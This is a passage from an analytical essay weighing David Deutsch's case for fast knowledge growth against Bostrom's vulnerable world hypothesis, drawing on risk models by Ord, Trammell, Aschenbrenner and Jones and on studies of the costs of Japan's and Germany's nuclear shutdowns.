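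These were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew the stakes were high. They had left something out of the model, so a second person could not have caught the mistake by repeating the arithmetic, and apparently nobody noticed it until the bomb went off. People did learn from the mistake, but they could do so only because nearly everybody survived it. The public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

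A reader's comment on *The Precipice* (2020), a blog post about Ord's book, says that Ord is concerned about the ignition estimate mainly because of this kind of mistake, since the same group also made an estimate about lithium. Two calculations are far too few to establish how often such groups go wrong. The ignition estimate also had an enormous margin and independent support from the stars, while the Bravo prediction had neither. But the comparison does show that expert criticism can miss a serious error in a closely related problem. This matters especially for technologies that have no natural experiment like the stars, and some researchers fear that the first critical attempt with advanced AI will be such a case.

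### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turned this worry into a formula. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe $X$ at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument $A$ is sound. The full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is one in a million. That accounts for nearly all of the total risk, which is about 1,000 times the report's own estimate.

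Ord and colleagues support the first of these numbers with evidence. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Papers also contain many errors that never lead to a retraction. But a safety report on a particle collider may be much more reliable than a typical medical paper, or less reliable. They also admit that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster would be if the report were flawed.

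Deutsch would reject these probabilities as inventions, but the main point does not depend on them. An argument cannot justify more confidence in its conclusion than people have in the argument itself, and fallibilists especially should accept this. So a forecast of "one in a billion" deserves little trust if it depends on a single 30-step chain of reasoning, as one collider study's did.

Ord and colleagues recommend using separate arguments that would have to fail for different reasons. They praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The study argued that any black hole it made would quickly decay, that a stable one would be unlikely to lose its electric charge, and that astronomers would already have seen stars destroyed if fast-growing ones were possible. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team of experts try to assess a risk objectively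 while a second, acting as devil's advocates, tries to show that the danger is real, with each team criticising the other. This is Popper's method applied where more is at stake, and it is a reasonable guide to what people should do before an action that might disable correction. It makes a hidden error less likely, but it is not guaranteed to find one like the lithium-7 mistake.

### Why past survival is weak evidence

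People have had nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying civilization. This is good evidence against a 10% annual risk of destroying it, but hardly any evidence against a 1% annual risk, which would still have left about a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026.

Another problem is that only survivors can examine the record. The operators of a collider at Brookhaven relied on the argument that natural cosmic rays had long produced similar collisions without destroying the Earth or the stars. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was poor evidence, because even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone examining the record would be on a planet that had survived. By then the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using estimates of when planets formed and still put the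 risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake was harmless in this case.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the point in 2010 to disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and called the effect an anthropic shadow. Suppose that catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets, and that observers survive on only 50 of those 500. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their records, although the true rate was 50%.

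Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not wonder about this if he had died, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such reasoning deserves. Survival is also better evidence about dangers that usually leave some observers alive than about those that leave none.

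The same bias affects Deutsch's claim that no civilization has died of too much scientific knowledge, while many died for lack of it. The civilizations that died were regional, so neighbours or later archaeologists could find out what happened to them. If a worldwide civilization destroyed itself with its own discoveries, nobody would be left to record it.

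## Faster knowledge growth against the vulnerable world hypothesis

Deutsch's first two premises are that nobody can foresee every danger, and that knowledge and wealth, and the speed at which they grow, protect people from danger. These fit together easily when the dangers come from nature, as asteroids do. But some dangers come from knowledge, since nobody could have exploded a hydrogen bomb before physicists learned how. If growing knowledge brings new dangers as well as new protection, faster growth makes people safer only when the protection increases faster than the dangers do.

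### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly to their benefit, but they cannot put any back. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck because technology policy has not been particularly careful or wise.

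Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

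In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the American government to close every university physics department. The students wonder what the danger was, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments seize batteries and ban glass, but glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's *optimistic* version, people end up without electricity, and police raid homes and execute people on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

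Szilard could not have known on his walk which of these worlds he lived in. Premise 1 supports Bostrom's argument as much as Deutsch's, because people who cannot foresee dangers also cannot know that the next invention will be harmless.

### What the hypothesis says

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they have moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people at present), a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade, or anything equally bad.

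The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for three features of the present world:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global problems of coordination, especially where states think their security is at stake.
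- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | Who does the damage | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | Easy nukes |
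| 2a | States or other powerful actors, because they gain by using destructive power | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first can destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons |
| 2b | A great many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees |
| 0 | Responsible people who run into a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into a strange form of matter |

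Type 1 depends on the size of the world's population. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, the world contains about 8,000 such people, and deterrence will not stop those who don't mind dying. Type 2b doesn't require malice. Bostrom guesses that perhaps half of the world's population would adopt a harmful practice if it saved each of them even 1% of their income.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is compatible with Deutsch's principle of optimism. Deutsch counts institutions as knowledge, so he could describe an effective world treaty as the knowledge that a vulnerable world lacks. Bostrom uses "technology" just as broadly, to include ideologies and institutional designs. Neither man thinks that people are doomed, but they disagree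 about what to expect if research continues while the world's institutions stay roughly as they are.

### Deutsch's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen expects humanity to last about another 700 years. He granted that open societies might invent safeguards faster than static societies invent weapons, but said that destroying things costs far less than building them. Patel put this worry to Deutsch and asked what would happen when a new kind of bomb costs $60,000.

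Deutsch answered that people have become safer over history, from asteroids and also from plagues, which once killed a third or a half of the population and might have killed everyone. He also rejected Bostrom's image, arguing that every white ball drawn "reduces the number of black balls in the jar". He added that this is not a law of nature and that the next ball could be black.

Deutsch's reply is partly right, because how dangerous an invention is depends on what else people know. A virus that would have devastated the world of 1900 might be only a nuisance to people who can design a vaccine in weeks. Bostrom accepts this too, since he says that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. But he also suggests imagining strings between the balls in his urn of inventions, so that drawing one pulls out others. Machines that make DNA to order, for example, help people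 produce both vaccines and viruses. A beneficial invention may therefore protect against some dangerous ones while bringing others within reach, and Deutsch's reply is a conjecture about which effect is larger.

Deutsch's evidence comes mostly from natural dangers, which posed little risk of extinction to begin with. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that this risk is below one in 870,000 a year, a bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. At an annual risk of one in 870,000, it would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving that long, and at a higher risk the chance would have been even smaller.

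The bound is about 0.01% per century, so knowledge cannot have removed much natural risk of extinction. Even a one in 1,000 chance per century that people will cause their own extinction with their inventions would be almost nine times the bound. Deutsch has a better case under Bostrom's standard of devastation, because plagues that killed a third of the people were well above its 15% threshold and medicine has made such plagues less likely. On the evidence Deutsch gives, knowledge has probably reduced the risk of natural devastation but created most of the risk of extinction.

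### How fast the risk has to fall

Suppose that the $k$th draw has a chance $p_k$ of being a black ball, given that people have survived until then. Their chance of surviving $n$ draws is

$$S_n = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If $p_k$ is constant, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the draws continue. If Deutsch is right, $p_k$ falls as white balls accumulate. Provided that no single draw is certain to be fatal, people have some chance of surviving for ever if $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \cdots$ is finite, and none if the sum grows without limit. The table compares three cases that all begin with a 2% risk.

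| Risk per draw | Survival after 100 draws | After 1,000 draws | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 13% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Shrinks by a tenth with each draw | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2% divided by the number of the draw | 90% | 86% | 0 |

In the last case the risk keeps falling, to only 0.002% by the thousandth draw, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit. So Deutsch needs to show that white balls remove black ones quickly enough to keep the sum finite, not just that each white ball removes some. The only reason he gives to think they do is the record so far.

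The contrast matters less over any period that people can plan for. The group in the last row has a better chance of survival than the group in the middle row for about the first 13,000 draws, and its chance would fall to a half only after about 600 trillion. For practical purposes, a slowly falling risk might be as good as one that falls quickly.

In the middle row, about 65% of all the risk comes in the first ten draws, before much protection has accumulated. Even if Deutsch is right about the long run, people at the start of the sequence have good reason to examine the next few balls carefully. The formula doesn't include time, so drawing the same balls over ten years or a hundred gives the same total risk unless the pace changes the risk of each draw.

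### Drawing several balls at once

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that speed does change the risk. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote in the urn, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus or buildings that can withstand small nuclear explosions. People are then in danger only if they draw the black ball before its antidote. If they draw many balls at once, they may draw both together.

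Faster knowledge growth reduces the risk by less than it might seem. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50% chance of drawing the black ball before the antidote. If they draw ten at a time, they have a 9% chance of drawing both together, and the chance of drawing the black ball first falls to about 45%.

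One critic replied to Tabarrok that discovering a technology is not the same as deploying it. A murderer has to release a virus only once, while health services have to get the vaccine to people all over the world. If an antidote from the same handful arrives too late to help, drawing ten at a time raises the chance of disaster to about 55% instead of lowering it.

Tabarrok replied that relative cost is what matters. A virus that costs $5 per infection might need a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents each, and he would count a remedy as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger as soon as the danger appears. This answers the objection only by definition, and it makes the original assumption much harder to believe. Every dangerous technology may have some remedy, but it is much less likely that each has one cheap enough to keep people safe from the day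 the technology is invented.

He has a better argument about the interval between a danger and its remedy. Suppose that at the present pace people would invent a weapon in 10 years and its antidote in 30. At double the pace they would invent them in 5 and 15 years, so the unprotected period would shrink from 20 years to 10. If it takes another 5 years to manufacture and distribute the antidote, however fast research goes, the period still shrinks from 25 years to 15. This is a real advantage of speed, but it depends on people surviving those 15 years, and on research into antidotes speeding up as much as research into weapons.

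Bostrom would rather change the order of the draws by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This requires some clue to a ball's colour before it is drawn, so he supposes that the balls have textures that provide one. Tabarrok doubts that governments would use such clues well. If they banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers, for example, companies that wanted fuel for power stations would obey and North Korea would not. That is a fair point about enforcement, but some clues are easy to read, since people can decide against developing biological weapons without foreseeing the future of biology.

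### Growth and the time spent in danger

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a more general case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with what they call state risk, which comes from living with the technologies that already exist. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which catastrophe strikes, and suppose that it depends only on the level of technology, $A$. The chance of surviving for ever is

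$$S_\infty = \exp\left(-\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt\right) = \exp\left(-\int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA\right),$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which technology advances. The second version adds up the risk level by level, and shows that people who pass through a dangerous level twice as fast run half the risk there. If some stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year, spending 50 years in it means a total risk of about 5%, and spending 25 years means about 2.5%.

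In this model, a general acceleration can never reduce the chance of long-term survival. If the yearly risk is already on course to fall fast enough, people reach safety sooner. If it isn't, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, but a permanent one can sometimes make survival possible. Stopping makes catastrophe certain eventually, because it holds the yearly risk constant for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and eventually one would end in catastrophe.

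None of this is a reason to expect the risk to fall, so they add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. The planner spends nothing on safety at first and then more and more, so the yearly risk rises and later falls. Economists call a similar curve for pollution a Kuznets curve.

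Whether the risk falls far enough depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The yearly risk then eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, as in the last row of the table of draws, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If $\gamma$ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, the risk falls faster, and people have a chance of surviving for ever. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, growth at 2% and a present risk of 0.1% a year, that chance is about 65%. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

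### When acceleration adds to the danger

The conclusion depends on everything speeding up together. In one example, dangerous technology accelerates while the tools for controlling it arrive no sooner than before, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero.

It also depends on the danger coming from existing technologies, whereas in Bostrom's urn it comes from new ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from new technologies transition risk, and make the yearly risk proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$, where $\dot{A}$ is the pace of technological progress. If $\zeta$ is 1, ten experiments in one year are as dangerous as ten spread over ten years, so speed makes no difference. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk of each new technology, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up. If $\zeta$ is below 1, a faster pace lowers the risk of each new technology.

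A good planner makes it more likely that speed helps, but this is partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is reasonable for a programme that tests sewage for new pathogens, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, going faster can eventually make people less safe, although standing still is never the safest choice while any existing technology is dangerous. This supports Deutsch against anyone who wants to stop altogether, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible.

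Most of the criticism concerns the planner. The discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* records Carl Shulman's objection that an early version of the model treats safety policy as the decision of one rational world community. According to a *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in that version, although new technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids Thorstad's objection because technology now raises the risk directly. Shulman's objection still applies, and they accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

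Nuclear disarmament is one such failure. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might annihilate them. Getting rid of most of these weapons would have made everyone safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data are consistent with the idea that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. Both may be true, because a rich country can buy safer cars by itself but cannot disarm its rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that risk may never fall if people hand control to advanced AI whose values were fixed before anyone recognised the danger.

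### How much risk riches are worth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for wealth, a question raised by Deutsch's talk of unlimited benefits. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a society that can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes his example, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If $\gamma$, which measures risk aversion, is 1, people should use AI for about 40 years. They would end up about 50 times as rich but would have run a one in three risk of extinction.

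The figure of 40 years follows if a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Count that as 6 points. Each year of growth then adds 0.1, and the expected value of stopping after $T$ years is

$$e^{-0.01T}\,(6 + 0.1T).$$

This is 6 if people never start, 6.7 if they stop after 40 years, and 6.3 if they stop after 80.

The answer changes sharply if $\gamma$ is 2 or more, because welfare then has a ceiling. If $\gamma$ is 2 and welfare again starts at 6, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth would not justify more than a one in seven chance of extinction, and realistic growth would justify much less. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at around 2% for people who are this averse to risk. Jones notes that the same caution applies to a sudden explosion of growth, so long as welfare has a ceiling. Faster, please!'s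 *AI acceleration* reports that people might reasonably accept more risk if AI helped them live longer, because they would then be weighing lives gained against lives lost.

These results weaken Deutsch's claim that the good from continued innovation has no limit while the harm is finite. Even if knowledge grows without limit, its value to the people who have it may be limited. This limit makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner more hopeful, since people who gain little from extra consumption will pay more for safety. The two papers differ mainly about the risk of stopping innovation. Jones treats stopping as perfectly safe, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it leaves people exposed to every dangerous technology they already have. Which view fits AI better depends on how much of that existing danger AI would remove.

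### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. He thinks that stopping all technological development is hardly realistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much, because in some scenarios a single murderous person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining two options are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

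To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. He argues that people may need to build such a system in advance, because a blogger could explain how to turn a newly published biology paper into a weapon before anyone had time to set up worldwide surveillance.

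Bostrom offers no overall verdict on stronger surveillance and global governance, though readers often think he recommends them. He says that the hypothesis gives people *a* reason to want them, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", with the equipment ready for anyone who wanted to use it.

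Popper and Deutsch would fear those dangers most. Critics of a government need to meet, plan and publish before the government knows what they will say, and people who think that every word is on record tend to keep to safe opinions. Officials, like Popper's utopian planners, would then stop hearing what had gone wrong. If a single world government did the watching, voters would also have no other government to compare it with. Faster, please! recounts that Ord calls the extreme case a "world in chains". Worldwide surveillance is itself a technology under Bostrom's broad definition, so it might turn out to be a black ball.

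Tabarrok adds that a government able to prevent disasters might not want to. Most states subsidise farming wastefully because a small group benefits, and a world state would do similar things on a larger scale. It would also have reasons to draw black balls, since new weapons would help it stay in power, and to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its rivals.

Bostrom answers that careful design could reduce the danger. Using the system might require permission from several independent bodies, and it could release only the facts needed for a particular decision. He also suggests that a cautious project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic after an attack. Both are reasonable but untested conjectures, and the institution would be hard to dismantle if they proved false.

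He does propose more limited measures. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories and have a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. They could also pay for better disease monitoring and air filters. These measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. But a parliament could repeal a licensing rule that turned out to be useless, and biologists who thought it foolish would still be free to say so.

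## Whether restraint blocks its own correction

Premise 4 of Deutsch's argument is that a rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe slows the growth of knowledge and wealth. This slowdown is more worrying if it also keeps people from learning whether the rule itself was a mistake. A government that wrongly allows a dangerous product will usually see some of the harm. If it wrongly bans a safe one, nobody runs the trials that would reveal the mistake, and the ban may stay in force indefinitely.

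### The self-sealing objection

A fallibilist could set out this complaint in five steps:

- A. Any judgement that an activity is too dangerous may be wrong.
- B. People find out whether it is wrong mainly by trying the activity and looking at the results.
- C. A ban stops them from trying it.
- D. Nobody sees the benefits that a mistaken ban prevents, so nobody complains about losing them.
- E. A mistaken ban therefore tends to last, whereas a mistaken permission does visible harm and people correct it.

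A restriction is self-sealing if it keeps people from getting the evidence that would show it to be mistaken. Such a restriction is a disabling error on a small scale, because it leaves people unable to correct that particular mistake.

A simpler complaint is that precaution has drawbacks, because whatever replaces the forbidden thing may be dangerous too. A regulator can answer it by estimating those drawbacks and taking them into account. According to the self-sealing objection, the regulator cannot make this estimate. A ban on coal fires in one city might be very expensive, but residents could compare their city with the next one and see what they were getting for their money. A worldwide ban on a drug for a rare disease might cause few deaths, but nobody would ever find out about them.

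The losses in step D can be invisible for two reasons. Sometimes people die and nobody connects their deaths with the restriction, though a statistician may find the connection later. In other cases the benefit would have come from something nobody ever made, so there are no records to search. The best evidence about the harm restraint does concerns deaths that statisticians could trace.

### Japan without nuclear power

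In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of the country's electricity. Power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because they used less heating.

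The economists used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities. Each region had a single electricity company, whose prices the government had to approve. Some regions had relied on nuclear power far more than others. It had supplied 44% of the electricity in Hokkaido but only 3% in Chugoku. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 33% in Hokkaido and 15% in Chugoku. Household demand did not cause this difference, so they could use it to estimate the effect of higher prices.

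When prices rose by 10%, households cut their electricity use by about 3% within two months, and responded more strongly in winter than in summer. A day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity was expensive, mainly through cardiovascular disease. In mild weather the price made no detectable difference, which fits with people heating their homes less. The economists estimated that the higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded similarly.

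Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. They cite a projected 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. The toll from higher prices in the cities they studied is slightly lower than that, so their conclusion depends on the national figure. They also seem to count the whole price rise, although some of it would probably have happened anyway, because oil was expensive and prices rose even in places that had used hardly any nuclear power. On the other hand, their total leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

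A government deciding whether to restart its reactors has to compare the harm of keeping them closed with the risk of another accident. Keeping them closed could not save anyone who had already died in the accident or the evacuation. The study does not estimate how likely another accident was, so it shows that the shutdown did large hidden harm, but not that the shutdown was a mistake. An earlier version of the study was titled *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). That advice is broad for a study of one country's response to one disaster.

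### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict what each power station would have produced with and without the closures. They found that the closures reduced nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and gas and imports replaced most of the rest.

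They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. They valued the benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, at $0.2 billion a year.

Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. Over 21 years the phase-out would cost about $250 billion, and the highest estimates for Fukushima put the cost of that accident at $750 billion. The benefits would equal the costs if the chance of a similar accident in Germany during that time were

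$$\frac{250}{750} \approx 0.33.$$

They cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if its reactors were as safe as others, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1%.

The cost is less certain than this suggests. When Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by half. The published version of their paper (2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. At €3 billion, the chance of an accident would have to be roughly one in ten to justify the phase-out, still far above 1%.

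This is good evidence that Germany made a costly choice, but not that precaution in general is a mistake. Someone who worried about air pollution could have used the precautionary principle to close the coal plants first, so the study counts as much against Germany's choice of which danger to guard against as against caution itself. The calculation also assumes that the worst possible accident can be given a price. That is reasonable for a reactor, because people could still learn from even a terrible accident, but not for a disabling error.

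### Finding the mistake and correcting it

Both studies support the simple complaint that precaution can do harm. However, they weaken the self-sealing objection, because the economists found the hidden deaths within a decade. They could do this because nuclear power had been in use for decades. Stopping an existing activity is an experiment, since researchers can compare the results before and after. A ban on something new allows no such comparison, so the studies provide little evidence about a gene drive that nobody has released.

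Finding a mistake does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people fear reactors more than coal smoke partly because a nuclear accident has an obvious culprit, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular power station's pollution.

Some governments have nevertheless started to reverse their restrictions:

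- Japan had restarted 15 reactors by October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). It had 54 at the time of the accident.
- The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to overturn a ban on new nuclear plants that had been law since 2018, as Blackburn (2026), in *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, reports. Opponents promised to force a referendum.
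- Taiwan's voters chose in November 2026 to end the policy that had closed the island's last working plant the year before, according to Wu (2026), in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*.

These reversals show that a restriction on nuclear power need not be permanent, though they don't prove that the original restrictions were mistaken. There is also little sign that studies of mortality caused the reversals. Taiwan's opposition party argued for nuclear power as a steady supply for the chip and AI industries, and a political scientist told Wu that the subject had hardly come up in the campaign. A shortage of electricity is easy to see, but the deaths in step D can go unnoticed in politics even after economists have counted them.

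### Learning about a ban while it lasts

People under a ban can learn from places without one. In 2024 a representative of Spain's clean-energy companies told a reporter to "look at Germany", which she considered a model for Spain's plan to close its reactors. By then German factories were shutting down after the loss of Russian gas. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) presents Germany as a warning, and reports that Spain has just elected parties that favour nuclear power, though energy did not decide the election.

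This source of evidence disappears if everyone adopts the same restriction. IUCN's draft moratorium on releasing engineered wild organisms would have asked all its members to wait at the same time. If only some countries held back, they could learn from a neighbour's trial of gene-drive mosquitoes, although the insects might cross the border before the trial had produced much evidence.

Laboratory work can also undermine the reasons for a ban. If campaigners fear that a gene drive will spread to a second species of mosquito, biologists can keep both species in a cage and see whether it spreads. But companies have little reason to study a product they may never be allowed to sell, so a ban on its use can end research that remains legal.

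An expiry date helps in a different way, by changing what happens if nobody acts. With one, IUCN's moratorium would have ended unless a later congress voted to renew it, instead of lasting until a congress voted to lift it. But legislators may know no more when a pause expires than when it began, so a pause designed to be lifted also needs a plan for learning more in the meantime.

Whether a restriction can be corrected also depends on what evidence would persuade officials to lift it. Taiwan's cabinet says that nuclear power can return only if its safety is assured, there is a solution for the waste, and society has reached a consensus. Engineers cannot test whether safety is "assured" unless someone defines the term, and a determined minority can always deny that there is a consensus. The strong precautionary principle has the same fault in an extreme form if it demands certainty, because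 no number of trials could satisfy it.

### Leaded petrol

Step E also assumes that people correct a mistaken permission because they can see the harm. Leaded petrol is a strong counterexample.

In 1921 the American engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined about 250 men in Ohio and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer experience might reveal slower kinds of harm, and asked for further publicly funded research. The government did not follow this up, and industry-paid scientists did most of the research for the next four decades. The United States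 began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s but did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The delay was partly financial, because manufacturers had designed engines for leaded petrol and refiners had invested in making it. But the petrol's success also made its harm harder to detect. Exhaust fumes had exposed nearly everyone, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Industry scientists treated the amount of lead in ordinary people's bodies as normal. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that it was typical but far from natural, perhaps 100 times what people carried before lead mining began. Some of the best evidence came after restrictions began. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

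Universal use had therefore removed the comparison that people needed, just as a universal ban would. But lead stayed in bones and polar ice, where Patterson could measure it. The benefits of an invention that nobody made leave nothing to measure, so the counterexample does not answer this part of the self-sealing objection.

Restrictions can create vested interests too. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's phase-out raised the annual operating profits of its hard coal plants by 64%. The companies that lost reactors also owned coal and gas plants, which may have softened their opposition to the phase-out. But a government that regrets closing a reactor can stop burning coal later, whereas some effects of deployment outlast any change of policy. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that Japan is running out of space for spent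 nuclear fuel and has no viable plan for disposing of it permanently.

### Which restrictions people can correct

How far a restriction seals itself depends mainly on where people can still gather evidence and what would bring it to an end.

| Restriction | Where people can still learn | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's halt to nuclear power | Decades of operating records, and countries that kept their reactors | Official approval to restart each reactor |
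| IUCN's draft moratorium | Laboratories and cages, and any releases by non-members | A vote at a later congress |
| The strong precautionary principle, if it demands certainty | Only trials that people already know to be safe | A proof of safety, which no trial can provide |

The objection holds for the strong rule in the last row. It is mostly wrong about Japan, where the cost of the halt was high but measurable. The draft moratorium falls in between, and its supporters could have made it easier to correct by adding an expiry date and funding caged experiments on the dangers they feared.

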